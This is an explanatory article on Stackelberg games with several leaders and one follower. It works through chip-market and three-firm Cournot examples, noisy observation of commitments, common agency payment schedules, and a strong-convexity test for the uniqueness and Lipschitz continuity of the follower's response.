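# Stackelberg games with several leaders and one follower

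## What these games are and the mathematics they need

A Stackelberg game with several leaders and one follower is a game theory model in which the players move in two rounds. In the first round, the leaders choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. In the second, the follower sees all of those choices and makes its own. How well each player does can depend on what everyone chose. The model comes from the economics of markets with a few large sellers. *Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (Hu and Fukushima, 2015) describes a standard modern case, the electricity market, in which power companies submit bids and a system operator sees every bid and then decides how much electricity to take from each company.

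A leader in such a game has to predict what the other leaders and the follower will do. The leaders all move at the same time, so one leader's choice can't affect what the others choose. The follower moves later and reacts to those choices, so a leader that raises its output may well cause the follower to cut back.

### Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome; for a firm, it is usually profit. Like most of the field, Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, assume that players are rational, meaning that each chooses a best response, a strategy that gives it the highest payoff given what it expects the others to do.

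Their example is a market for memory chips with two producers. If the firms together put Q million chips on the market, each chip earns a profit of 12 − Q dollars. If one firm expects the other to make q million chips, it expects to earn x(12 − q − x) million dollars by making x million. This profit is zero at x = 0 and x = 12 − q and highest halfway between, so the firm's best response is (12 − q)/2. When both firms choose at once, their outputs are best responses to each other only if each makes 4 million chips. Each chip then earns $4, and each firm earns $16 million. Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed a two-firm market along these lines in 1838, and economists still call the simultaneous choice of outputs Cournot competition.

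The pair (4, 4) is a Nash equilibrium, which is a list of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one list counters another if each strategy in it is the best its player can do against the other players' strategies in the other list. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. Outputs of 6 and 3 are not an equilibrium, because although 3 is the best reply to 6, the best reply to 3 is 4.5, so the firm making 6 would earn more by making less. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players. If the two firms made 3 each, they would each earn $18 million, more than at (4, 4), but either one could then earn even more by raising its output.

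In a *pure* equilibrium, every player makes one definite choice. Some games have no such equilibrium. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of a vendor who can inspect a customer or not, and a customer who can comply or cheat. If the customer is sure to comply, the vendor does better not to inspect. But if the vendor is sure not to inspect, the customer cheats. Inspection then becomes worthwhile, and if the vendor is sure to inspect, the customer complies again. In the only equilibrium, the vendor inspects with probability 0.1 and the customer cheats with probability 0.2. This is a *mixed* equilibrium, meaning that at least one player randomises. Nash proved that if each player has finitely many pure strategies and may randomise, at least one equilibrium exists, though it may not be pure.

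### One firm moves first

In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the book now available in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). In it he revisited the two-firm models of Cournot and Joseph Bertrand and considered what happens when one firm leads and the other follows.

Now the first chip maker commits to an output x before the second one chooses, knowing that the second will respond with (12 − x)/2. The leader's profit is then x(12 − x − (12 − x)/2), which simplifies to x(12 − x)/2 and is highest at x = 6. The follower produces 3, and each chip earns $3. The leader's profit rises from $16 million to $18 million, while the follower's falls from $16 million to $9 million. Working back from the last move is called *backward induction*.

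These outputs are not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would like to drop to 4.5 once the follower has settled on 3. But if the leader had chosen 4.5 at the start, the follower would have produced 3.75, and the leader would have earned just under $17 million. So the leader benefits from moving first only if the follower can see the commitment and the leader can't reverse it.

Because the follower moves second, its strategy is also now a complete plan, with an output for every output the leader might choose. Suppose the follower plans to make 4 no matter what. The leader's best reply to that plan is 4, and 4 is a best response to 4, so this too is a Nash equilibrium of the game with a first mover. But the plan is a bluff, because if the leader made 6, the follower would earn $8 million by making 4 and $9 million by making 3. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring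 the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every self-contained remainder of the game, including remainders that play never reaches. The economist Eric Maskin, commenting on the translation of von Stackelberg's book, remarks that the 1934 model anticipated this concept by many years.

### From one leader to several

Stackelberg also considered the case where both firms try to lead, which he called a Bowley duopoly. As Wako and Ohta explain in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, it has no equilibrium in its classic form, because each firm wrongly assumes that the other will follow. In the chip market, each would make 6, expecting the other to make 3. Together they would make 12, and the profit on every chip would be zero.

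In a game with several leaders and a separate follower, each leader treats the other leaders as Cournot rivals who move at the same time, and expects a reaction only from the follower, who moves later. *Stackelberg-Nash-Cournot Equilibria* (Sherali, Soyster and Murphy, 1983) models one leader facing any number of followers, who compete among themselves as Cournot firms. *A Multiple Leader Stackelberg Model and Analysis* (Sherali, 1984) extends this to several leaders, each of which takes account of the followers' true reaction curve, and includes Cournot's and Stackelberg's models as special cases. Sherali showed that an equilibrium exists, but, as Hu and Fukushima point out, he assumed that every leader can anticipate the followers' combined reaction exactly.

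### The formal definition

*Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne, 2025) sets out the version with a single follower. There are N leaders, numbered i = 1, …, N. Leader i picks xᵢ from a set Xᵢ, where xᵢ may be one number, such as an output, or several, such as a bid for each hour of the day. The full list of leaders' choices is x, and x₋ᵢ is the same list without leader i's entry. The follower picks y from a set Y. Leader i has cost fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y), the follower has cost g(x, y), and each player wants to minimize its own cost. A profit is treated as a negative cost.

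1. All N leaders choose simultaneously.
2. The follower observes the whole list x.
3. The follower chooses the y in Y that makes g(x, y) smallest.

If the follower has exactly one best choice y for each x, these choices define its *response function*, y(x). A leader that knows this function can substitute it into its own cost, which becomes fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)). This eliminates the follower's choice as a separate variable and leaves the *reduced game*, an ordinary simultaneous game among the leaders.

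A *leader-follower equilibrium* is a list x* such that, for every leader i and every alternative xᵢ in Xᵢ,

fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*, y(x*)) ≤ fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*, y(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*)).

The left side is leader i's cost at the equilibrium, and the right side is its cost after a deviation. The rivals' choices are the same on both sides, but the follower's choice changes because the follower sees the deviation and reacts to it. It's easy to write y(x*) on both sides by mistake, but the inequality would then describe a game in which everyone moves at once, and the answer in the chip market would go back from 6 and 3 to 4 and 4.

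A leader-follower equilibrium is subgame perfect. The follower's strategy is the whole function y(x), and y(x) is the follower's best choice after every list x, including lists the leaders never choose. The leaders choose without seeing one another's moves, so no leader's move opens a subgame of its own. The leaders' choices therefore only need to form a Nash equilibrium given the follower's strategy, and the inequality is exactly this condition. Conversely, when the best response is always unique, a subgame-perfect follower must use y(x), so every pure subgame-perfect equilibrium is a leader-follower equilibrium.

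The one real difference from Stackelberg's duopoly is that backward induction ends in a game among the leaders instead of a single leader's maximisation problem. That game may have many pure equilibria or none.

### The standard assumptions, in pictures

Morri and colleagues make two main assumptions about the follower:

- for every list x, the follower's problem has exactly one solution;
- the response function is Lipschitz, meaning that for some fixed number M, the distance between y(x) and y(x′) is never more than M times the distance between x and x′.

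Both depend on the shape of the follower's cost, above all on how strongly it curves upward in y. A single response is desirable because, if the follower has several equally good answers, a leader's cost depends on which one the follower picks, and the leader cannot enforce the one it prefers. *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints* (2025) gives this difficulty as the reason the literature usually assumes that the follower has a single best response.

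Morri and colleagues assume that each leader's set Xᵢ is compact and convex, and that each leader's cost fᵢ is smooth, convex and Lipschitz. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a crescent isn't, because the line between its tips passes outside it. A set of points in ordinary space is *compact* if it is bounded and includes its own edges, like the outputs from 0 to 12, including both ends. Without the 12, a firm that wants to produce as much as possible has no best choice, because for any output below 12 there is a larger one that is also below 12.

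A *convex function* has a bowl-shaped graph, and the straight line between any two points on the graph never dips below it. A player minimizing a convex function who can't improve by a small step can't improve by a large one either. A function is *continuous* if it has no jumps. The *Lipschitz constant* M limits how fast a function can change. If M is 2, then moving the leaders' choices by one unit moves the follower's by at most two. Some continuous functions have no such constant. The square root of x is continuous, but its graph is so steep near zero that no M is large enough.

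The *gradient* of a function lists its slopes, one for each variable. On a hillside, it points straight uphill and is longer where the ground is steeper. It is zero at the bottom of a smooth bowl, so one usually looks for a minimum by finding where the gradient is zero. But it is also zero at a hilltop and at a mountain pass. A point that meets this first-order condition, adjusted at the edges of the set, is a *stationary point*, and it may or may not be an optimum.

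The convexity assumption applies to fᵢ as a function in which y is a separate variable. Once y(x) replaces y, the function may no longer be convex, and Morri and colleagues describe these games as nonconvex even though they assume convexity at the start.

### Three firms, two of them leading

For example, three firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Firms 1 and 2 are the leaders and choose outputs x₁ and x₂ at the same time. Firm 3 sees both outputs and then chooses its own output, y. Each firm may pick any output from 0 to 12.

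Leader 1 earns x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂ − y), leader 2 earns x₂(12 − x₁ − x₂ − y), and the follower earns y(12 − x₁ − x₂ − y). The costs f₁, f₂ and g are the negatives of these profits. The choice sets are compact and convex, and each cost is strictly convex in the firm's own output. Expanding f₁, for example, gives the term x₁².

This is the chip market with a second leader. A single leader could count on the follower to produce less when the leader produced more. Here both leaders can count on that, and they compete for the sales the follower gives up, so how much each leader produces depends on how much it expects the follower to cut back.

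## Setting up the game: what leaders commit to and what the follower sees

Suppose firm 1, one of the two leaders, considers raising its output by one unit. Whether it should depends on the profit formulas, but also on whether firm 2 can still adjust, whether firm 3 will see the change, and whether firm 1 has committed to a fixed output or to a rule for setting one. With the same profit formulas, different assumptions about timing and information lead to an output of 3, 4, 4.8 or 6 for firm 1.

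### Which choices a leader holds fixed

In the definition of a leader-follower equilibrium, a leader considering a deviation holds its rivals' choices fixed but lets the follower react. *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2014) gives an example in which the leaders are users of a communication network who each decide how much traffic to send. A network manager sees the traffic and allocates the flows, and every user bears the full burden of the congestion. A user considering sending more has to work out how the manager will reallocate the flows, but takes the other users' traffic as given because they decide without seeing what that user sends. The game would be different if a leader used its own model of how its rivals will react, called a conjecture.

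In the three-firm market, if firm 2's output is fixed at x₂, firm 1 faces the same problem as the lone chip leader, except that the market has room for 12 − x₂ units instead of 12. The lone leader's best output was half of 12, so firm 1's is (12 − x₂)/2. By the same reasoning, firm 2's best output is (12 − x₁)/2, and both conditions hold only when each leader makes 4. The follower then makes 2, the price is 2, and the leaders earn 8 each while the follower earns 4.

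A modeller who mistakenly holds the follower's output fixed along with the rival leader's gets Cournot competition among three firms, in which each makes 3 and earns 9. But 3 is not firm 1's best choice once the follower can respond. If firm 1 makes 4.5 while the rival stays at 3, the follower cuts its output from 3 to 2.25, and firm 1 earns about 10.1.

Now suppose that the leaders move one after another, and firm 2 sees firm 1's output before choosing its own. Firm 1 anticipates that firm 2 will produce (12 − x₁)/2 and that the follower will produce (12 − x₁ − x₂)/2. Firm 1's profit is therefore x₁(12 − x₁)/4, which is highest at x₁ = 6. The outputs of firm 1, firm 2 and the follower are 6, 3 and 1.5, and their profits are 9, 4.5 and 2.25. Firm 2 earns little more than half of what it earned as a simultaneous leader. *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly* (2026) analyses such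 markets, substituting the last firm's response function into the second firm's problem and both responses into the first firm's.

The sequential model is easier to handle because each firm solves an ordinary maximisation problem when its turn comes, and no two firms have to best-respond to each other simultaneously. A game with simultaneous leaders may have no pure equilibrium, but *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly* recounts Robson's 1990 proof that a general sequential quantity game with any number of firms has one. This makes it tempting to assume an order of moves that the market doesn't have.

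One way to catch this is to ask what firm 1 would do, starting from outputs of 6 and 3, if firm 2 couldn't notice a change. Firm 1 would cut its output to 4.5 and earn about 10.1 instead of 9. So an output of 6 makes sense only if firm 2 waits to see firm 1's output before choosing its own. Companies that submit sealed bids by a common deadline neither wait for nor see each other's bids. Sometimes the players choose the order themselves. Konrad and Leininger studied a sequential contest in which everyone pays their bid, win or lose, and found that the strongest contestant may move late when contestants choose their own timing.

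*Stackelberg Independence* (2019) defines a property under which every firm produces what it would if no firm moved after it. A lone first mover then produces the monopoly output, which is 6 in the linear example, however many firms follow. The example's two simultaneous leaders behave this way too, each producing 4 with or without a follower. Leaving the follower out of the model would therefore still give the right outputs for the leaders, which can hide the error, but it would put each leader's profit at 16 instead of 8.

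### What the follower sees

The response function y(x) takes the leaders' actual choices as its input, which means that the follower must read them exactly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what remains of the first mover's advantage if the follower reads them with a little noise. His example has one leader and one follower, each with two actions, S (for Stackelberg) and C (for Cournot). Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, lists the payoffs, given here with the leader's first:

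| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both move at once, the leader plays C, because its payoff is one higher than from S whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is C, and both get 4. If the follower can see the leader's action, it copies it, so the leader plays S and gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, which matches the leader's action 99 times in 100. If the leader is certain to play S and the follower knows it, a signal of C must be a misreading, so the follower ignores it and plays S. But then the leader can switch to C and collect 6, so the leader cannot play S in a pure equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium is the simultaneous outcome, in which both play C and the follower disregards the signal. Bagwell shows that, in general, with any noise, however slight,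 the pure equilibria are exactly those of the simultaneous game. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, add the condition that the second mover must always have a single best response.

The same reasoning applies to the three firms. Suppose the follower observes the leaders' outputs with small errors, and any observation is possible after any output. If it expects the leaders to produce 4 each, it produces 2 whatever it observes. Firm 1 then gains by cutting its output to 3, which earns it 9 instead of 8. The only pure equilibrium is 3, 3 and 3, where every firm earns 9. Bagwell's single leader earns less when the follower observes its output with errors, but here both leaders earn more. When the follower could see their outputs exactly, each leader had a reason to produce more so that the follower would produce less, and together they drove the price down to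 2.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure equilibria. His game also always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. According to Huck and Müller, if the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε in this equilibrium. The follower plays S after a signal of S, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a signal of C.

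With ε = 0.01, the leader plays S 99% of the time, and the follower responds to a signal of C as if it were S about 49% of the time. A signal of C is equally likely to come from a misread S (probability 0.99 × 0.01) or a true C (probability 0.01 × 0.99), so the follower is indifferent between its two actions and willing to randomise. Its randomising makes the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader earns about 4.99, almost the full 5.

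A third equilibrium is close to the simultaneous outcome, with the leader playing S only 1% of the time. Turocy computed all three and found that the equilibrium with strong commitment exists as long as the signal is correct at least 75% of the time.

Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome, and laboratory evidence gives it some support. Huck and Müller had 120 economics students play a similar game for five rounds, with no noise, 1% noise or 10% noise, and 20 leaders in each condition. With 1% noise, 13 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. If players were learning Bagwell's pure equilibrium, these numbers should have fallen. Still, five rounds of a game with two actions are weak evidence about markets, and with 10% noise 6 of the 20 leaders still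 played C in the last round.

The guarantee is weaker when there are several leaders. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, barring exact coincidences in the payoffs, games with small noise have equilibria close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noise-free game. This may not be the outcome the modeller computed, because arbitrarily small noise can eliminate a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium.

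The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small observation cost brings equilibrium payoffs back to those of a game in which the follower can't see the leader, because a follower who already expects a particular output has no reason to pay to confirm it. The value of commitment returns if players are only boundedly rational. It can also survive with fully rational players if they randomise. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy and finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

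A leader may commit to probabilities over its actions, in which case the follower has to see those probabilities. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a game where the leader commits to playing its first action with probability p. The leader earns 3 + p if p is below ½ and 1 + p if it is above. Committing to a single action earns at most 3, at p = 0, while p = ½ earns 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. The follower can't tell from a single move whether p was 0.5 or 0.6, so a leader with no record of past play and no public announcement can't count on earning 3.5.

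A follower may also see some leaders' choices but not others. Suppose that firm 3 sees firm 1's output but not firm 2's. It has to act on a belief about x₂, so assume that it always expects firm 2's equilibrium output, whatever firm 1 does. Only firm 1 can then influence firm 3's output, even though firm 2 also chooses before firm 3. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, while firms 2 and 3 each produce 2.4 and earn 5.76.

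*Equilibria Under Passive Beliefs for Multi-leader-follower Games with Vertical Information* (Ceparano and Morgan, 2015) studies a case with several followers, each of whom sees only one leader's action. Two manufacturers each offer a private wholesale price to their own retailer, and the retailers then set shop prices. Subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria here, because no subgame begins after the manufacturers' offers. In the paper's example, the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, including some in which a retailer would answer any unexpected offer with an absurdly high shop price.

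To narrow these down, the modeller has to specify what a retailer believes about the other manufacturer's offer when its own manufacturer makes a surprising one. Under *passive beliefs*, the retailer still expects the other manufacturer to make its equilibrium offer, and the game has a single equilibrium, with a wholesale price of 2/5. If the retailer instead infers that the other manufacturer made the same surprising offer, an equilibrium exists with a wholesale price of 1/3. These beliefs affect the price even though neither manufacturer makes a surprising offer in equilibrium.

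### A single choice or a schedule

A leader can also commit to a *schedule*, which states what it will do for each action the follower might take. Suppose the lone chip maker could bind itself to make 6 million chips if the follower makes none and 12 million if the follower makes any. Every chip the follower made would then sell at a loss, so the follower would make none, and the leader would earn $36 million instead of $18 million. But the leader would have to be bound to a threat that would also hurt itself, and it would have to set its output after the follower had moved, so this is the wrong model for outputs fixed in advance.

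It is often the right model for payments, since the payer can wait and see what it got. Economists call the situation *common agency* when several *principals* (the leaders) pay one *agent* (the follower). *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses a version in which all the principals move simultaneously, and each principal i names a payment fᵢ(s) for every action s the agent could take, so xᵢ is now a list of payments. The agent then picks the action with the largest total payment after subtracting its own cost.

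Suppose a task costs the agent 5 and is worth 4 to one principal and 3 to the other. Together they value it at 7, so doing it creates a surplus of 2, but neither principal would pay for it alone. They offer payments of t₁ and t₂ if the agent completes the task and nothing otherwise.

Offers of 3 and 2 form an equilibrium. The agent just covers its cost, and each principal gains 1. Neither principal can do better by changing its offer, because raising it would waste money and lowering it would make the agent refuse the task. Any two offers that sum to 5 also form an equilibrium, as long as neither principal pays more than the task is worth to it, so t₁ can be anything from 2 to 4. These equilibria are all efficient and differ only in how the principals split the surplus.

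They depend on the agent working when it is indifferent. If it refused at exactly 5, the principals would have to offer slightly more, and however little they added, one of them could do better by adding half as much.

It is also an equilibrium for both principals to offer zero. If one offers nothing, the other would have to pay 5 to get the task done, but the task is worth only 4 to the first principal and less to the second. Neither gains by raising its offer alone, so the task doesn't get done and the surplus of 2 is lost.

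Bernheim and Whinston argue for setting such equilibria aside. They call a schedule *truthful* if the differences between its payments match the differences in what the actions are worth to the principal, except that no payment goes below zero. A truthful principal that pays nothing if the agent doesn't work would offer its full value for the task, which is 4 for one principal and 3 for the other. The two offers would total 7, and the agent would work, so the zero offers aren't a truthful equilibrium. A principal loses nothing by being truthful, because its best responses always include a truthful schedule. For example, if the other principal offers zero, an offer of 4 does as well as an offer of zero, because the agent turns down both.

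They prove that every truthful equilibrium is efficient. They also prove that if principals can talk and deviate jointly in ways they would then want to stick to, only the payoffs of truthful equilibria survive. In the example, the two principals could agree on 3 and 2, and neither would want to back out. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, in *Common Agency and Coordination*, extend the efficiency result to cases where money doesn't transfer one for one between the parties. If the principals can't talk, the argument for truthful equilibria is their simplicity, and zero offers remain a serious possibility.

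The same failure can occur even when every bidder makes a large offer. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's auctions, bidder A values the two halves of an object at 6 and 5, and the whole at 8. Bidder B values the halves at 5 and 6, and the whole at 7. Giving A the first half and B the second would create a total value of 12. But if each bids 7 for the whole and nothing for either half, neither can profit by bidding for a half, since nobody has bid for the other half. A gets the whole object, for a total value of 8. The auctioneer earns more this way, collecting 7 instead of the 3 it would collect in the truthful equilibrium.

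In many jobs the principals can't see what the agent did, so Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, let them pay according to results. In any equilibrium where the agent takes part, the combined payments bring about the agent's action as cheaply as possible, though that action may be the wrong one. There is also always an equilibrium where the agent turns everyone down, because if all the other principals offer very low pay, the remaining one may as well do the same.

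The model needs payment schedules rather than single numbers. If the two principals handed over their payments in advance, the agent would keep the money and skip the task, so the model would predict only payments of zero. But schedules make the follower harder to analyse. The agent jumps from not working to working as the total offer for the task passes 5, so its response has no Lipschitz constant.

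### Checking a model on paper

1. Change one leader's choice, keep its rivals' choices where they were, and recompute the follower's response before comparing payoffs.
2. For each pair of leaders, find out whether either one sees the other's choice before making its own. If so, they move in sequence.
3. List everything that y(x) depends on, and confirm that the follower has this information, exactly and at no cost, when it acts. If it doesn't, solve the simultaneous game too and see how far the answer moves.
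4. If the follower misses some of the choices, write down what it believes about them, including after a surprise.
5. Write each leader's commitment either as a fixed choice or as a function of what the follower does. For a function, check that the leader can observe what it pays for and can't back out afterwards.
6. State what the follower does when it is indifferent.

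## Checking the follower: is there one response, and how fast does it move?

In the three-firm market, the follower's response is (12 − x₁ − x₂)/2, so it has one best output and cuts it by half a unit when a leader adds one. Many followers have no such formula. Suppose firm 3 also pays production costs of eʸ − 1. Its best output then solves 2y + eʸ = 12 − x₁ − x₂, which can't be solved for y in terms of ordinary functions. Hori, Tsuyuguchi and Fukuda (2023) point out in *A method for multi-leader-multi-follower games by smoothing the followers' response function* that followers with logarithmic utilities, which are common in economics, can raise the same problem.

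A modeller can still check that the follower's response is unique and Lipschitz without solving for it. The check uses two numbers, which measure how strongly the follower's cost curves upward in y and how much its slope in y changes when the leaders change their choices.

### The L/μ test

Write G(x, y) for the gradient of the follower's cost g with respect to y, with the leaders' choices x held fixed. The cost is *strongly convex* in y with modulus μ > 0 if, for every x and any two choices y and z in Y,

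g(x, z) ≥ g(x, y) + G(x, y)·(z − y) + (μ/2)|z − y|².

The first two terms on the right describe the tangent to the graph at y. A convex function never falls below its tangents, and a strongly convex one rises above them at least as fast as a parabola. If y is a single number and g is smooth, μ can be any positive lower bound on the second derivative. If y has several components, the second derivatives form a matrix, g_yy, and μ is a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the least curved direction.

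The second number, L, limits how fast the gradient changes with the leaders' choices:

|G(x, y) − G(x′, y)| ≤ L|x − x′| for every y in Y.

Suppose both conditions hold and Y is a closed, convex, nonempty set that doesn't depend on x. Then the follower has exactly one best response to every x, and

|y(x) − y(x′)| ≤ (L/μ)|x − x′|.

Wang (2026) states this result for a Stackelberg follower in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*. In *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) prove a version for problems where one player minimises what the other maximises.

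If y minimises the cost over a convex set, a small step from y towards any other point z of the set can't lower the cost, so G(x, y)·(z − y) ≥ 0. Strong convexity then puts the cost at z above the cost at y by at least (μ/2)|z − y|², which makes y the only minimiser. A minimiser exists because the cost eventually grows at least quadratically in every direction, so only a bounded part of Y needs to be searched.

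For the speed limit, take two lists x and x′ with responses y and y′. Each response belongs to Y, so each can serve as the "other point" in the optimality condition of the other:

G(x, y)·(y′ − y) ≥ 0 and G(x′, y′)·(y − y′) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives

[G(x′, y′) − G(x, y)]·(y′ − y) ≤ 0.

Strong convexity at x, applied once from y to y′ and once from y′ to y, gives

[G(x, y′) − G(x, y)]·(y′ − y) ≥ μ|y′ − y|².

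Subtracting the first of these from the second removes G(x, y):

[G(x, y′) − G(x′, y′)]·(y′ − y) ≥ μ|y′ − y|².

The bracket is the difference between the gradients at y′ under the two lists, so its length is at most L|x − x′|, and the left side is at most L|x − x′| times |y′ − y|. If y = y′, the bound holds immediately. Otherwise, dividing by μ|y′ − y| completes the proof.

In the three-firm market without production costs, g = y² − (12 − x₁ − x₂)y and G = 2y − 12 + x₁ + x₂. The second derivative of g in y is 2, so μ = 2. If the leaders change their outputs by d₁ and d₂, G changes by d₁ + d₂, which is never more than √2 times the distance √(d₁² + d₂²). So L = √2, and the Lipschitz constant is √2/2, or about 0.71. No smaller constant works, because if both leaders add one unit, their list of outputs moves a distance of about 1.41 and the follower cuts its output by 1.

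With production costs of eʸ − 1, L stays the same and the second derivative becomes 2 + eʸ, which is at least 3 when output is zero or more. The constant is therefore √2/3, or about 0.47, even though the response has no simple formula.

It is better to measure L from the mixed derivatives alone, as Wang does. Lin and colleagues use one constant for the whole gradient, including how it changes with y, so their ratio can never be below 1. In the market without production costs, it would be 1.37, nearly twice the true value. The units of the follower's payoff don't affect the ratio, because counting profit in cents instead of dollars multiplies both L and μ by 100.

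With several components, the least curved direction may not lie along an axis. Suppose two leaders set prices for nearly identical products, and the buyer's cost includes the two payments, some terms linear in the quantities, and ½y₁² + ½y₂² + 0.99y₁y₂. The curvature in each quantity separately is 1, but it is only 0.01 in the direction that swaps one product for the other, because the buyer finds them nearly interchangeable. L is 1, so L/μ is 100. If one leader raises its price by 1 while the buyer is buying plenty of both products, the buyer takes about 50 fewer units from that leader and about 50 more from the rival.

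The follower's cost may also have corners. *Accelerated Stochastic Algorithms for Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2019) derives the same kind of ratio by comparing costs instead of gradients with respect to the minimiser's variable. For example, that argument still works if the follower pays a surcharge on every unit above 2, because the corner stays at 2 whatever the leaders do.

A corner that moves with the leaders' choices, however, can stop curvature from slowing the follower. Suppose the follower minimizes 50y² + 200|y − x|, where the second term penalizes missing a target x. For targets between −2 and 2, its best choice is y = x, so it moves as fast as the target despite the curvature of 100. No finite L exists, because G jumps by 400 when x passes y. Wang's model has a corner of this kind, because the leader sets a quality target for a program that runs an AI agent's tasks,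 and the program loses utility if it falls short. Wang says that the result applies only after smoothing the corner, and that nobody has verified strong concavity for the trained follower.

### The derivative of the response

The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the response can move anywhere. A leader deciding whether to produce a little more also needs to know the rate at its current choice. If y(x) lies in the interior of Y, the gradient there is zero, so G(x, y(x)) = 0 for all nearby x as well. Differentiating with respect to x gives g_yx + g_yy y′(x) = 0, where g_yx contains the mixed second derivatives, and therefore

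y′(x) = −g_yy⁻¹ g_yx.

This formula comes from applying the implicit function theorem to the follower's first-order condition. It requires continuous second derivatives and an invertible g_yy. In the market without production costs, the formula gives −½ for each leader. With production costs and leaders' outputs of 4 each, the follower solves 2y + eʸ = 4. The numerical solution is y ≈ 0.84, so the derivative is −1/(2 + eʸ), or about −0.23. This follower therefore cuts output less than half as much in response to a small increase in a leader's output.

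The formula fails where a constraint starts or stops binding, and it can also fail while the constraint binds. If the leaders' total output exceeds 12, the follower produces nothing, and a small change in x₁ doesn't alter that. The true derivative is 0, but plugging y = 0 into the formula still gives −½. This error is easy to make in code because g_yy is invertible, so no warning appears. The formula assumes that the gradient is zero, which is usually false at a binding constraint.

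### A response with a kink

The simplest response with a kink is

y(x) = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂),

which belongs to a follower with cost ½y² − (1 − x₁ − x₂)y and choices y ≥ 0. When the leaders' total is below 1, the derivative is −1 for each leader. When the total is above 1, the derivative is 0. When it is exactly 1, a leader that adds a little gets no reaction, and a leader that cuts back by a little gets an equal increase from the follower.

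At such points, Hori and colleagues use *directional derivatives*, which measure the rate of change in a given direction. If the leaders move in direction (d₁, d₂) from a point where the total is 1, the response changes at the rate max(0, −d₁ − d₂). This rate is 0 for (1, 0) and 1 for (−1, 0), whereas with an ordinary derivative the rates for opposite directions would differ only in sign.

The response is still Lipschitz, because the proof of the theorem doesn't require y(x) to be differentiable. Here μ = 1 and L = √2, so the Lipschitz constant is √2. Moving from (0, 0) to (½, ½) covers a distance of about 0.71 and changes the response from 1 to 0, which is exactly the most the bound allows. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) recounts a two-leader game in which Jong-Shi Pang and Masao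 Fukushima used this response, and that game has no pure equilibrium.

Herty, Steffensen and Thünen (2020) give a formula for a whole family of followers like this in *Solving Quadratic Multi-Leader-Follower Games by Smoothing the Follower's Best Response*. Their follower chooses a list y to minimise ½yᵀQy − b(x)ᵀy, subject to y ≥ l(x) in every component. Q is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and b and l are differentiable functions of the leaders' choices. The unique response is

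y(x) = max(Q⁻¹b(x), l(x)),

taken component by component.

Because Q is diagonal, the follower's cost splits into a separate parabola for each component, ½qᵢyᵢ² − bᵢ(x)yᵢ, with its lowest point at bᵢ(x)/qᵢ. If this point is at least lᵢ(x), the follower picks it. Otherwise the cost rises as yᵢ increases from lᵢ(x), so the follower picks lᵢ(x). Setting Q = 1, b = 1 − x₁ − x₂ and l = 0 gives the kinked response above. Setting Q = 2, b = 12 − x₁ − x₂ and l = 0 gives max(0, (12 − x₁ − x₂)/2), the market follower's response for every pair of outputs.

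If Q isn't diagonal, the formula can be badly wrong. Let Q have 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it, with b = (3, −3) and l = (0, 0). The unconstrained optimum is (3, −3), so the formula gives (3, 0). But 3 is the best first component only when the second is −3. The lower bound holds the second at 0, so the first component's condition becomes 2y₁ = 3 and the true response is (1.5, 0). The L/μ test still applies, with μ = 1, the smaller eigenvalue of Q.

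A kink is a nuisance for methods that use gradients. Herty and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth function. For the response max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), with t = 1 − x₁ − x₂ and a small ε > 0, one of their versions is

½(t + √(t² + 4ε²)).

The approximation is off by at most ε, and the error is largest at the kink. There, its derivative with respect to each leader's choice is −½, midway between the true slopes on either side.

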